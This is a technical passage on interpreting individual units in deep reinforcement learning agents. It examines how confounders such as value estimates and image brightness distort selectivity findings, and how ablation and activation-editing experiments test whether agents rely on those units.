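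It is better to compare near and far frames on which the agent is equally likely to go up, but this example has no such frames. Adjusting for a third variable only works if the recording contains both situations at the same value of that variable. If it doesn't, more frames of the same kind won't help.

The value estimate can confound in the same way. In the Atari recordings, the units in the part of the network that computes values all ended up next to each other, with nearly identical activity that followed the value of the current state. *Rastermap* suggests that training may have given these units too little information to become different from one another. Such units would appear selective for almost any situation that is better or worse than average for the agent. A researcher whose only labels were "ball approaching" and "ball receding" would probably mistake a value unit for a direction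 unit. Researchers can check for this by grouping frames with similar value estimates and comparing the situations within each group.

### Day and night in Enduro

Enduro's day and night differ above all in how they look, and the arithmetic of a single ReLU unit is enough to turn that into selectivity. Take an 8 by 8 window in the first layer with a weight of 0.05 on each of the 64 pixels of the latest frame, no weight on the older frames, and a constant of −1.5. If the road has a brightness of 0.7 by day (on a scale from 0 to 1) and 0.2 by night, the activations are:

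day: max(0, 64 × 0.05 × 0.7 − 1.5) = 0.74

night: max(0, 64 × 0.05 × 0.2 − 1.5) = 0

This unit only adds up brightness, but because it is active by day and inactive by night, it would count as selective under any of the scores described earlier.

Splitting the frames by brightness doesn't work here because the recording contains no bright nights. Researchers could instead darken daytime frames to the average brightness of night, leaving the road and cars in place, and check whether the day units become inactive. If they do, brightness explains their selectivity. If they stay active, they may respond to colour contrasts or shapes that the darkening preserved. Some changes in activity could also occur because the agent never saw darkened daytime frames in training. The published recordings don't include this test.

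The reported differences between layers fit the brightness explanation fairly well. The first layers work directly on pixels, so they should differ most between a bright and a dark picture. The later layers, where most of the shared units were found, have to produce values for the same few steering actions in every condition. But the same pattern would appear if the agent drove differently on ice, with early units that detect the ice and later units that control steering in every condition.

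Having separate groups of units active by day and by night doesn't show that the network does different things in the two conditions. One unit might respond to a car ahead when the car is dark against a light road, and another when the car is light against a dark road. If both units affect steering in the same way, they serve the same function even though they respond to different images.

### A wall unit that training never touched

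*Visual Radial Basis Q-Network* has an example in which appearance explains the selectivity completely. The agents play two tasks in the shooting game Vizdoom. In one, they have to shoot a monster in a square room, and in the other they have to collect health packs to stay alive. For greyscale images, the network has 2,001 units, each of which compares one soft-edged patch of the image with a preferred shade of grey:

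h_i = exp(−Σ((S − μ_i) · G_i)² / 2σ²)

S is the image, μ_i is the unit's preferred shade, and G_i is a mask that is close to 1 at the centre of the patch and close to 0 far from it. The sum runs over all pixels. The activation is 1 if the patch has exactly the preferred shade and approaches 0 as the difference grows, and σ determines how fast it drops.

The researchers chose the patches and preferred shades at random and never changed them. Training adjusts only the weights that turn the 2,001 activations into action values. To see what single units respond to, they picked one for each task and used 5,000 images to plot where the agent stood and which way it faced at different activations. In the monster task, the unit fired only when a wall was to the agent's left. The health-pack unit fired when its patch contained floor, and not when the agent faced a wall.

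"Wall on the left" accurately describes when the first unit fires, but it would have been just as accurate before the agent played any games, because in certain positions the wall puts the right shade of grey into the unit's patch. With this many random patches to search, it is also easy to find some with a simple description. In the monster task, about 32 per cent of the units exceeded an activation of 0.01 in at least some states, which leaves around 640 to choose from.

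The agent still learned to play with these units, and in the monster task it reached the maximum reward. Its selective units were therefore drawn at random, and training only determined how the agent used them. According to the paper, recognising the monster takes a combination of units. A unit that fires when the wall is visible stops firing when the monster stands in front of it, but it would also stop for any other object.

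The researchers counted active units in 1,000 states from an agent that moved at random, repeating each action for a random number of frames. This precaution is useful in recordings generally, because random moves don't depend on what is on the screen. It removes the link between situation and next move that caused the trouble in the Pong example. The previous move can still matter, because an agent that has just turned left sees different things from one that has just turned right. A random player may also rarely reach the situations that matter most to a skilled player.

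### The same frame with two candidate moves

Researchers can separate situation from action more directly if the network takes the action as an input. In *Local Reinforcement Learning with Action-Conditioned Root Mean Squared Q-Functions*, Wu and Ren (2025) trained such agents on MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games on a 10 by 10 grid. Their network receives the game state and one candidate move, and estimates the value of that move. A researcher can thus feed it the same state twice, once with "left" and once with "right", and any difference in activation must be due to the candidate move.

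Each layer of the network also makes its own value estimate and learns from its own error, whereas most networks are trained by passing error signals back from the output through all the layers. Wu and Ren looked at the first layer of an agent for Breakout, a game in which the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play. They show the 20 units, out of 400, with the highest average activity. These units were more active for the candidate move "left" when the ball was heading to the left of the paddle, and for "right" when it was heading to the right.

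This is less surprising than it sounds, because in this network the value estimate is itself a measure of the spread of a layer's outputs:

Q = √(average of (y_i − ȳ)²)

Here y_i are the layer's outputs and ȳ is their average. Outputs of 0, 2, 0 and 2 give a value of 1, and outputs of 0, 4, 0 and 4 give a value of 2. To rate one move above another, the layer has to spread its outputs more widely, so the design makes larger activations for the better move almost inevitable. The pattern is best read as an effect of the value assigned to the move, and it gives little evidence about whether particular units specialise in particular scenes.

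Wu and Ren also averaged the activity of the 20 units over 100 states. Most units were about equally active for both moves, and a few seemed more active for one. They suggest that their training objective may encourage specialised units, each recognising certain kinds of favourable signal. The averages are a poor test of this idea. If "left" is correct in half of the states, a unit that outputs 4 for the correct move and 1 for the wrong one averages 2.5 for both moves. It appears to respond equally to each, although its activation depends strongly on the combination of ball and move. Choosing the 20 most active units also excludes any that respond strongly but only in rare states.

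Another of their comparisons shows how much the design of the input can affect selectivity. They trained a second version without the candidate move as an input and compared the two versions' first-layer activations on 200 randomly chosen states. In the second version, the activations formed tight groups that corresponded almost entirely to the action. In the version with the move as input, they depended more on the state and correlated mildly with the estimated value. This version also played Breakout much better, averaging a return of about 85, compared with about 55. A researcher who recorded only the weaker agent would have found far more units that seem dedicated to a move, even though the game was the same and the network almost the same.

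### Units that match a labelled feature

*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* starts with a labelled game situation and searches for units that respond to it. In capture-the-flag, two teams try to carry each other's flag back to their own base, and a player who is tagged while carrying a flag drops it. The agents see only the screen, but the researchers could read the true state of the game from the game engine. They analysed the units in the network's recurrent memory, whose activations depend on earlier frames as well as the current one.

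The researchers first examined all the units together. They defined 40 yes-or-no questions about the game, such as whether the agent has the flag, and asked each about five points in time, from 20 frames ago to 20 frames ahead. For each of the resulting 200 features, they trained a classifier that uses a weighted sum of all the units' activations. They measured its quality by the probability that it ranks a random frame with the feature above a random frame without it. For "both flags are lying around away from their bases", this probability was 91 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for an agent trained by playing against copies of itself.

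The single-unit test used recordings of 100 five-minute games against scripted opponents, or 450,000 time steps. The main agent had four highly selective units, and the comparison agent had only two. The paper describes one of the units as active exactly when the agent's teammate holds the flag, and another shows whether an opponent holds the agent's own flag.

"Exactly" is too strong, because an accuracy of 97 per cent allows 13,500 wrong steps out of 450,000. As explained earlier, how serious that is depends on the base rate, which the description of the criterion omits. The classifiers that use all units don't have this problem, because their quality measure doesn't depend on the base rate.

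The paper found that information about the flag features could be read from many units together after about 45,000 training games, but single units did not indicate those features sharply until about 200,000. A search for selective units at the earlier stage would have found little and might have led to the wrong conclusion that the agent did not yet encode who held the flag.

The two agents differ in too many ways to attribute the main agent's greater skill to the four units. The main agent trained with a population of 30 agents instead of copies of itself, had an evolving internal reward instead of fixed points, and had a memory with a fast and a slow part instead of a single one. Any of these differences could have produced the extra units without the units contributing to its play.

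Appearance may be a confounder here too. Players can see the status of the flags on their screens, so a unit could pass the test by responding to a small patch of the display. To find out what the units respond to, the researchers computed how much a slight change in each pixel would change each unit's activation. They show one sequence for the unit that indicates an opponent holding the flag. At first, the unit was most sensitive to the opponent carrying the flag. Two steps later, it was sensitive to both opponents. After another two steps, when the carrier had been tagged and the flag was back, it was sensitive to the information on the display.

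This makes it unlikely that the unit only detects the display, because then the opponents should not have mattered. But this is a single situation, and sensitivity to small changes doesn't show what would happen if the display were wrong or missing. A clean test would change the display and leave the rest of the game as it is. If the unit follows the changed display, it is detecting the display, but if it still follows the actual flag, it must have combined information from other sources, possibly over several seconds.

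The agent's own behaviour might explain some of the selectivity for a teammate with the flag, if the agent acts differently at such times, for example by following the teammate. The paper tracked this habit over training and found that it became very common around the middle and had mostly disappeared by the end, so it is unlikely to explain a unit that is selective in the finished agent. Other habits could still play a part, and so could the value estimate, because a team whose member carries the flag is closer to scoring. Comparing frames with similar value estimates would help here too.

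### Social units and goal units

The capture-the-flag agents received no training signal about who holds the flag, except through the game's rewards. By contrast, the agent in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), a paper by DeepMind's Cultural General Intelligence Team, was trained directly to represent other players. Its task is to visit coloured goal spheres in the right order, which it isn't told but can learn by following an expert player. It receives +1 for entering the right next sphere, −1 for entering a wrong one, and nothing for going straight back into the sphere it last visited.

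The agent's recurrent memory has 512 units. The team reports that some are easy to interpret, including individual units that encode social information and goal states.

The social units may result from a part of training called the attention loss. At each step, a small additional network uses the memory's output and the agent's current action to predict where the nearest other player is, and training reduces the prediction error. When the agent is alone, this part of the loss is zero. Training therefore pushes the memory units to carry information about the other player's position, so it is not very surprising to find units that do. The agent also senses its surroundings through a grid of rays that return the type of object they hit, and "another player" is one of the types. At least while the expert is in view, a social unit could simply pass on this input.

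The agent's behaviour provides better evidence that it retains what it has learned from the expert. The team compared its score with the expert present throughout (A_full), present only for the first half of the episode (A_half) and absent throughout (A_solo), where E is the expert's own score:

CT = ½ · (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ · (A_half − A_solo)/E

An agent that ignores the expert scores about 0. One that follows perfectly but forgets everything when the expert leaves scores ½ · 1 + ½ · 0.5 = 0.75, and one that also remembers the order perfectly scores about 1. In the simplest test worlds, with four goals, no obstacles and recorded human players as experts, the agent scored 0.85. In separate tests, it kept scoring well for several periods of 900 steps after the expert left.

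The network's weights do not change during these tests, so once the expert is gone, the order of the goals must be stored in the recurrent memory. This is strong evidence that the 512 units together hold information that came from the expert, but it doesn't imply that a single unit holds it. A unit that shows whether the expert is *present* need not hold any of that information. Agents trained without the attention loss could not even partly solve the task. This means that the extra training signal was needed for learning, not that the finished agent depends on a particular social unit.

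The expert's presence can also be correlated with time and with the agent's route. If the expert leaves halfway through every recorded episode, a unit whose activation rises or falls with time will seem to respond to the expert. The training episodes avoid this because the expert appears and disappears at random moments. The route is another possible confounder, since the agent follows the expert when it can. But this agent often continues on the same route from memory after the expert leaves, so researchers can compare the same stretch of the route with and without the expert, which most recordings don't allow. If a unit's activation differs between the two, neither the place nor the direction of travel can be the reason.

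The rules of the task also help identify what goal units respond to. Entering a sphere usually brings a reward, so a unit that fires at that moment might respond to the sphere or to the reward. A sphere unit should fire on every entry, whether the reward is +1, 0 or −1, while a reward unit should respond differently in the three cases. A skilled agent makes few mistakes, so the recordings should include some episodes from early training or without an expert.

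### Formulas and drifting dots

A single label such as "teammate has the flag" may miss what a unit responds to, which is a reason to match units with logical formulas, as *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* does. For example, one unit in the spacecraft agent scored 0.984 for "left leg and right leg on the ground".

A more detailed description is not necessarily a better explanation, because many features become true together when the craft lands. Suppose that both legs are on the ground in 62 frames of a recording, and that the craft is at rest in 61 of those frames and no others. A unit that fires exactly when the craft is at rest would then score 61/62, or 0.984, for "both legs on the ground". Separating the two descriptions would require frames in which the craft slides along on both legs or hovers motionless in the air. The unit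 could also be tracking value, since a craft that is safely on the ground has little further reward at risk. Searching through many formulas makes it easier to find one with a high score, but it doesn't provide more of the frames needed to tell these descriptions apart.

Experiments on perceptual decisions make it easier to collect the frames that are missing from games. In *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning*, agents judge the direction of drifting dots, and the experimenter controls how strong the drift is. A trained agent will nearly always answer correctly when the drift is strong, so a unit that follows the drift looks the same as one that follows the answer. The agent makes more mistakes when the drift is weak, and those trials make it possible to distinguish the two units. If the dots drift left and the agent answers "right",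 a drift unit should behave as it does on other leftward trials, and an answer unit as it does on other trials with the answer "right".

In such a task, the trials the agent does badly on are therefore the most useful for working out what a unit responds to. Selectivity scores will usually be highest on the easy trials, where the drift and the answer are correlated and the units are hardest to tell apart.

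## What happens when selective units are removed

Researchers ablate, or remove, selective units to test whether an agent needs them, which recordings alone do not show. The result depends on what they replace each unit's activation with, how they test the damaged agent, and which other removals they use for comparison.

### Zero or the mean

The simplest way to remove a unit is to set its activation to zero on every frame, which for a convolutional channel means zeroing the whole grid. Many ReLU units already output zero on a large share of frames, so later neurons often receive this value from them. But zeroing a unit that always outputs about 10 also removes a baseline that later neurons have adjusted to.

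Mean ablation fixes a unit at its average activation, which removes only its variation. Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues chose this method in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) to test whether robot-arm agents use their recurrent memory. They reasoned that zeroing the memory could harm performance even if the agent remembered nothing useful, because the network might rely on a constant offset from the memory.

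Fixing a unit at its mean is also a problem, because the unit may never output that value. The bursting unit from the earlier comparison outputs 40 on 10 per cent of the frames with an opponent in view and 0 on the others, so its mean on these frames is 4. Zeroing it changes its output on 10 per cent of them, but fixing it at 4 changes its output on all of them. This might explain why Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found, in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, that fixing units at the mean damaged their image classifiers more than zeroing them. They therefore used zero in all their ablation experiments.

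Zeroing a unit and fixing it at its mean activation are both worth testing. If only zeroing harms play, the agent needs the unit's usual level of activation but not the changes in it.

In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across ten lanes of traffic, and an agent that ignores the cars and always moves up gets about 65 per cent of the best possible score. Norton describes an agent with random, untrained convolutional layers that had five active units in its first fully connected layer and scored 20.8. Zeroing those five units reduced the score to 0.0, which Norton takes as evidence that the agent's information about the game passes through them.

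Zeroing the five units in the first layer reduced the score to 0.0, but zeroing the active units in the next layer raised it to 22.4. With the next layer zeroed, the network's output can hardly depend on the screen, so the agent must have been repeating one move, evidently "up". The intact agent therefore played no better than one that ignores the traffic. Zeroing the first layer also makes the output constant, but apparently at a different move, so the drop to 0.0 is not evidence that the five units respond to cars. Fixing those units at their mean activations would have been a better test.

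### From a unit to a move

The arithmetic of the output layer shows how a unit's selectivity and the effect of removing it can come apart. Let h(i) be the activation of unit i in the last hidden layer, and w(a,i) the weight from this unit to action a. The network's score for the action is:

z(a) = b(a) + Σ w(a,i)·h(i)

where b(a) is a constant. In a DQN, these scores are the action values, and in a PPO agent the network converts them into probabilities. Removing unit i changes the score of action a by:

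- −w(a,i)·h(i), if the unit is set to zero
- −w(a,i)·(h(i) − mean of h(i)), if it is fixed at its mean

Suppose a unit outputs 4 when an opponent is in view and 0 otherwise, and is connected to every action's score with a weight of 1. It is as selective as a unit can be. Zeroing it lowers every score by 4 when an opponent is in view, so the same action still scores highest. A PPO agent's action probabilities don't change either, because they depend only on the differences between scores.

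A unit that always outputs 2, with a weight of +1 to "left" and −1 to "right", has no selectivity, but zeroing it lowers the score for "left" by 2 and raises the score for "right" by 2. This shifts the gap between them by 4 in every situation, which could change many moves. Fixing the unit at its mean, which is also 2, leaves both scores unchanged.

Whether a shift changes the move depends on how far ahead the leading move was. If "left" leads by 6 and the unit contributes 4 of that, "left" still leads by 2 after the removal, so an agent that always takes the highest-scoring move still chooses it. If the agent instead draws its moves from probabilities, and these are the only two moves available, the probability of "right" rises from 0.2 to 12 per cent. Norton tested damaged agents that always took the highest-scoring move, as did Dai and colleagues, so both studies may have missed effects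 of this kind.

Other units can also hide a unit's contribution. Suppose two units with identical activations each add 4 to the lead of "left" over "right", and the rest of the network favours "right" by 3. The lead is 5 with both units, 1 with either one removed, and −3 with both removed. Testing the units one at a time would suggest that neither matters, although together they decide the move. Leavitt and Morcos raise this objection to single-unit ablation in general.

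There is no such simple formula for units in earlier layers, because their output passes through further ReLU units. These may block a large change, or a small change may switch them on or off.

### Recorded frames and live play

After removing units, researchers can test the network on frames recorded from the intact agent or let the damaged agent play new games. With recorded frames, both versions of the network receive the same input, so any difference in their moves is due to the removal. But a count of changed moves doesn't show which changes matter. A wrong paddle move may have no effect while the ball is far away but lose the point just before contact.

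In live play, removing a unit can affect most volleys even if it rarely changes the agent's move. If it changes the move on 2 per cent of frames, independently from frame to frame, the chance of at least one changed move in a 60-frame volley is 1 − 0.98⁶⁰, or about 70 per cent. The agent can also correct errors during play, since after moving its paddle the wrong way it sees the new position on the next frame and can move back.

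The effect of removing units is hard to measure in live play because the damaged agent meets different states from the intact one. An agent that can no longer aim might lose its fights early and spend the rest of the episode without an opponent in view. Its average score then mixes the direct effect of the removal with the effects of everything that followed, and the "opponent in view" frames from before and after the removal no longer show the same kinds of encounter.

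Researchers can save the game state at 200 moments when an opponent comes into view, run the agent from each one with and without the unit, and compare the next few seconds of play. They can also switch the unit off only while an opponent is in view. If this harms performance as much as removing the unit for the whole game, the agent depends on the unit mainly in that situation.

### Comparison units and the double test

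Removing any unit can disturb a network, especially if the unit is highly active or has large outgoing weights. A fair test therefore also involves removing randomly chosen units from the same layer that have a similar mean and spread of activation but are not selective. If removing these units does as much harm, selectivity does not explain the effect.

Even then, damage confined to one situation doesn't show that the unit is dedicated to it, because the situation may simply be harder. An agent that aims at a moving opponent needs precise moves, and almost any disturbance could spoil its aim before it spoiled an easier task. The double test deals with this by removing two units and measuring performance in two situations. In this invented example, unit A is selective for "opponent in view" and unit B for "own flag stolen":

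| Network | Shots that hit | Stolen flags recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 80% | 70% |
| Unit A removed | 50% | 69% |
| Unit B removed | 79% | 40% |
| Comparison units removed, average | 78% | 68% |

Removing unit B harmed flag recovery more than shooting, so the greater harm to shooting when unit A was removed cannot be explained by shooting simply being more fragile. These results don't show what each unit does. Unit A, for example, might detect the opponent, hold the aim steady or trigger the shot. The flag units of the capture-the-flag agent and the social units of the agent that learns from an expert would be natural candidates for the same test.

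The double test requires a separate measure of success for each situation. If only the total score were measured, unit B would look unimportant in a game with few stolen flags.

### The Pong agent with three active units

Norton's Pong agent, which has three active units (42, 47 and 54), is the clearest example of an agent in which a unit's selectivity doesn't match the effect of removing it. The Fisher ratio in the table, described earlier, measures how well a unit separates the agent's moves.

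| Unit | Fisher ratio | Correlation with value estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0.724 | 0.513 |
| 47 | 0.801 | 0.277 |
| 54 | 0.014 | 0.516 |

Removing unit 54 cut the average result from +19.4 to +7.4. Norton calls this decline catastrophic, although the damaged agent still beat its opponent by about seven points. There are no figures for removing unit 42 or unit 47 alone, so it is unclear whether unit 54 matters more or less than those two units, which distinguish moves.

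According to Norton, units 42 and 47 mainly support the choice of move, while unit 54 mainly supports the value estimate. As further evidence, Norton reports that a small network can predict the value estimate from the three units' activations, accounting for 99.3 per cent of its variance. But the agent's own network computes the value estimate from this layer, and the layer's other 61 units are practically silent, so the three activations must determine the estimate almost completely, whatever each one encodes.

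Even if unit 54 encodes value, that doesn't explain the damage to play, because the agent doesn't use the value output to choose moves. Unit 54 connects to the action scores through a second fully connected layer, which allows at least two explanations for the damage.

Unit 54 may supply a background level. Suppose a neuron in the second layer computes max(0, h(42) + h(54) − 10), and unit 54 always outputs 10. The neuron then passes on unit 42's activation unchanged. Setting unit 54 to zero would make the neuron output zero unless unit 42's activation exceeds 10, which would lose most of the information from unit 42. Unit 54 would therefore be essential even though its Fisher ratio is zero.

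Unit 54 may also cancel a part of unit 42's output that is irrelevant to the move. Suppose unit 42 outputs 5 + d + s, where d is +1 or −1 depending on which way the paddle should go, and s ranges from −4 to 4 with the ball's distance from the paddle. If unit 54 outputs 5 + s, subtracting it from unit 42 leaves d. Unit 42 is then a poor guide to the right move without unit 54, even though unit 54 alone carries no information about that move. This would also explain the correlation with value, because the ball's distance could well affect how much reward the agent can expect.

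Fixing unit 54 at its mean would distinguish between these explanations. The agent's result should stay near +19.4 if it depends only on the background level, and fall if it depends on the cancellation. In either case, a Fisher ratio computed for one unit at a time could not have predicted the damage, because the effect depends on how later neurons combine the units.

Norton also removed all the active units of the first layer at once in six other Pong agents, three with random convolutional layers and three trained in full. Every agent then scored −21.0, the worst possible result. Norton takes this to confirm that the active units are necessary, but any network with a silent first layer gives the same output on every frame, and an agent that repeats one move can hardly win points in Pong. Removing the inactive units instead is more informative. In another agent, which had three active units,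 zeroing all the inactive ones lowered the score only from +15.2 to +14.8, so the three active units were enough for nearly all of its skill.

Ablation also shows less early in training, when an intact agent may already have the worst possible score. Norton repeated the test on saved copies of three agents and found that the ablated agents scored −21.0, the worst possible, after 5 million training steps. Norton concluded that the active units were already necessary at that point. But two of the three intact agents also scored −21.00 then, so removing their units could not have lowered their scores.

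### Poles and pendulums

Meyes and colleagues removed blocks of units from agents trained on three balancing tasks: swinging up a pole attached to a cart, swinging up a pendulum without a cart, and keeping a pole upright on a cart. Each network had a first layer of 400 units and a second of 300. They zeroed a block of neighbouring units, tested the agent on its task, then moved the block along by ten units and repeated the test. The blocks covered between 5 and 90 per cent of a layer.

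The order of units in a fully connected layer has no meaning, so each block is effectively a random sample. The experiment therefore gives a good idea of how much damage removing a given number of units does, but it doesn't test the removal of units chosen for their selectivity.

The damage depended on both the task and the layer:

| Task | Removals in the first layer | Removals in the second layer |
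|---|---|---|
| Swing up a pole on a cart | steady decline as blocks grow | sharp drop even with small blocks |
| Swing up a pendulum | steady decline as blocks grow | little effect up to a third of the units |
| Balance a pole on a cart | generally no effect up to half of the units | sharp drop even with small blocks |

A few removals improved the result. Meyes and colleagues suggest that some units compete with each other, so removing one side can help.

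They also suggest that the first layer represents how to swing up the pole and the second how to control the cart. The results in the table resemble a double dissociation, but each task had its own trained network. Damaging the second layer in one agent and the first layer in another can't show that a single network divides the work this way. The agents may differ because of the tasks' inputs, the required precision or chance in training. Training several agents on each task would at least show how much of the difference is due to chance. A stronger test would use one agent that has to swing up the pole and then balance it, and would remove the same units during only one phase.

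Meyes and colleagues then measured selectivity for actions by computing, for every damaged agent, how strongly each surviving unit's activation correlated with the agent's output over an episode. In the cart swing-up task, removing units 100 to 119 made the agent fail, and the remaining units' correlations were high on average and varied widely. The researchers proposed that the task depends on units involved in control generally rather than units tied to one direction of movement. But removing units 270 to 289 also made the agent fail, and in that case the correlations were low and varied little. In the pendulum task, agents with higher correlations performed better.

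These correlations come from live play, so they may result from failure rather than cause it. In one case, a damaged agent dropped the pole, which then spun at high speed until the episode ended. Units that respond to the pole's angle would behave very differently in such an episode even if the network's computation had not changed. Replaying the intact agent's frames through the damaged network would remove this difference in input.

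### Robot arms

Dai and colleagues removed units one at a time from agents that control simulated robot arms. The agents see the scene through a camera and receive a reward when the arm reaches a target. The researchers compared two robots, Fetch and Jaco, and trained some agents with domain randomisation, which keeps changing the scene's colours and textures so that the agent learns to cope with unfamiliar surroundings. Some agents also received readings from the arm's joints. These combinations gave eight kinds of agent, and the researchers tested the best of five agents of each kind.

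Dai and colleagues zeroed each channel of the two convolutional layers in turn and measured how many fixed targets the arm could still reach. Removing any one channel had little effect on the Fetch agents' performance. The effects varied more in the Jaco agents, where a few channels in the first layer were very important. Dai and colleagues attribute this variation to the difficulty of the Jaco task, in which targets can be anywhere in a three-dimensional space and the agent controls the speed of each joint.

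The measure of success may also have hidden some damage. An arm succeeds if it gets within 10 centimetres of the target in 20 steps, so an agent that takes a detour and corrects it in time counts the same as one that goes straight there. Counting the steps to the target would detect smaller effects.

One result suggests that units should not be judged by what activates them. The researchers used activation maximisation, which adjusts an artificial image step by step to activate a channel as strongly as possible. For one first-layer channel in a Jaco agent, the resulting image was almost black, and the channel looked dead. Yet the agent's success rate fell from 81 to 72 per cent when the researchers removed it. These figures probably come from a test with noise added to the camera image, because agents of this kind reached about 99 per cent of targets with normal images. The Jaco test used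 125 targets, so if the noise made the two runs independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 5 percentage points, and chance could account for much of the 9-point drop.

Agents trained with domain randomisation did better under noise, but their performance varied just as much as that of agents trained without it when a single channel was removed. Dai and colleagues had expected less variation because they thought randomisation would make the channels more redundant. Under noise, removing some channels improved performance, perhaps because those channels responded to details that were useful only in the training images.

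Fixing every recurrent memory unit at its mean had a much clearer effect. Among Fetch agents without joint readings, the average success rate fell from 98.3 to 65.8 per cent for the randomised agents, and from 100 to 98.8 per cent for the others. Because the method preserved the memory's average level, the larger drop shows that the randomised agents relied on changes in memory during an episode, but not which memory units were responsible.

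### The dispute over image classifiers

Whether selective units matter more than others has been studied far more in image classification than in reinforcement learning. Researchers can measure a unit's selectivity for a class (such as "bedroom"), remove the unit and count the network's mistakes on a fixed set of images. The network's answers don't affect which images it sees next, so the problem of changing states doesn't arise.

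Morcos and colleagues compared each unit's class selectivity index with how much the network's overall error rose when they removed that unit. In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the rank correlation was only 0.095, and many highly selective units had little effect. In a convolutional network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective channels tended to matter less. In its summary of the finding, DeepMind (2018), the researchers' employer, wrote that highly selective neurons are no more important than non-selective ones.

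Zhou, Sun and colleagues objected in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) that overall accuracy was the wrong measure. In a network that recognises 365 kinds of places, removing a channel that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 per cent and on bedrooms by 15 per cent. Overall accuracy is an average over all classes, so a loss of 23 percentage points in one class lowers it by only about 0.06 points (23/365).

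For more than half of the channels in the last convolutional layer, removing that channel alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 per cent. Part of this could be chance, because the measure uses only the worst result among 365 classes. Each class has 200 test images. If removing a channel changed whether the network classified an image correctly for 10 per cent of images, with gains and losses equal on average, the worst class would typically lose 6 or 7 percentage points by chance.

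Two control experiments suggest that chance is not the whole explanation. When Zhou and colleagues removed the ten channels that mattered most for a class, one after another, accuracy on that class fell by more than 40 per cent on average, while removing random channels made almost no difference. They also removed random directions, each of which mixes the activations of many channels. Removing a single channel usually reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class more than removing a random direction did. Picking the worst-affected class would inflate both results, so it can't explain this difference.

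Researchers still disagreed about how well selectivity predicts this damage. Zhou and colleagues describe the relationship as particularly strong. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) describes it as significant but relatively weak, with a correlation of about 0.22 in magnitude. Two of its three authors had worked on the original study. Some highly selective units were critical for a class, but many were unimportant.

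In a different test, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict which class a unit's removal would harm most, based on the unit's selectivity for every class. On new networks it was right for 38 per cent of units, compared with about 0.3 per cent for random guesses. Selectivity is therefore very informative about where the damage will occur, but even with all the scores, the classifier was wrong for most units.

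Leavitt and Morcos asked a different question: does a network need selective units in order to learn the task? They argued that ablation can't answer it, because training has already adapted the rest of the network to the unit's presence. Instead, they added a term to the training objective:

loss = classification error − α·(average class selectivity)

A negative α penalises selectivity during training, and a positive α rewards it. In one network, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by more than 2 per cent. In another, the researchers could cut average selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 without affecting accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of about 2 per cent. Rewarding selectivity made all the networks less accurate. The researchers also checked whether selectivity had shifted from single units to weighted combinations of units, and found that this was not the main effect.

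This shows that a classifier can do well with very little class selectivity in its units, but an ordinary network may still use the selective units it has. A network trained without them may have found another way to do the task.

For game-playing agents, the most useful lesson from the dispute is to measure damage in each situation separately. The correlations are harder to apply. Each class in an image classifier has its own output, so a unit selective for bedrooms can directly raise the score for "bedroom". An agent's outputs are a few moves that it uses in many situations, with no output for "opponent in view". The units in these studies are therefore more like units selective for a move than units selective for a situation. Morcos and colleagues left open whether their results hold for features other than the classes a network is trained to identify.

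## What happens when activations are edited or protected

Removing a unit tests whether an agent's behaviour depends on it, while editing a unit, by setting or shifting its activation during play, tests whether its activity is enough to produce the behaviour. The two tests can give different results. An agent may not need a unit that has a duplicate, but raising that unit's activation may still change the agent's move. An agent may also need a unit that supplies only a background level, even though no value of that unit could make the paddle follow the ball.

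### Values that never occur in play

For a unit in the last hidden layer, the effect of an edit follows from the formula for removal. Setting unit i to a value v changes the score of action a by:

w(a,i)·(v − h(i))

Suppose a unit's activation stays between 0 and 4 in normal play, and its only outgoing connection is to the score for "right", with a weight of 0.1. The unit can then add at most 0.4 to that score. If "left" leads by 1.5 when the unit is at 0, the unit can't change the move in normal play. Setting it to 20 adds 2.0, so the agent goes right, and the edit wrongly suggests that the unit could steer this move in a real game.

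A very large value in an earlier layer can also activate later ReLU units that normally output zero, so the resulting behaviour may come from a computation the agent never otherwise uses.

Researchers can avoid extreme values by replacing a unit's activation on one frame with its activation on another. Each unit then stays within its normal range, but the network may still end up with a combination of activations that never occurs without editing. For example, some channels may encode the goal as being on the left while the rest of the network encodes it as being on the right.

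### Moving the cheese inside the network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) used both kinds of edit on an agent that looks for cheese in a maze. Langosco and colleagues had trained this agent with PPO on mazes where the cheese was always in the top-right 5 by 5 squares. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner.

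A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations. Mini and colleagues compared the grids for the same maze with the cheese in different places and visually identified 11 channels whose positive activations moved with the cheese.

Choosing channels by eye is hard to reproduce. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, inspected a network from the same family and found no channel in a later layer that was active only at the cheese. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier finding, because they may have looked at a different layer, and a channel can track the cheese while also responding to other things.

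Mini and colleagues tested their 11 channels by replacing the channels' activations with those from another "donor" maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, a donor maze with the cheese in the same place should not change the agent's moves. In 200 mazes, they checked the agent's most probable move at the square where the routes to the cheese and to the corner diverge. This move changed in 40 per cent of cases when the donor maze had its cheese elsewhere, and in 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place. The channels must therefore carry other information too. The 40 per cent is hard to judge on its own, because the new location may require the same move as the old one, and the agent sometimes ignores the cheese.

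A further test on 30 mazes included randomly chosen channels for comparison. It measured the average change in action probabilities over all free squares:

| Channels replaced | Donor cheese in the same place | Donor cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

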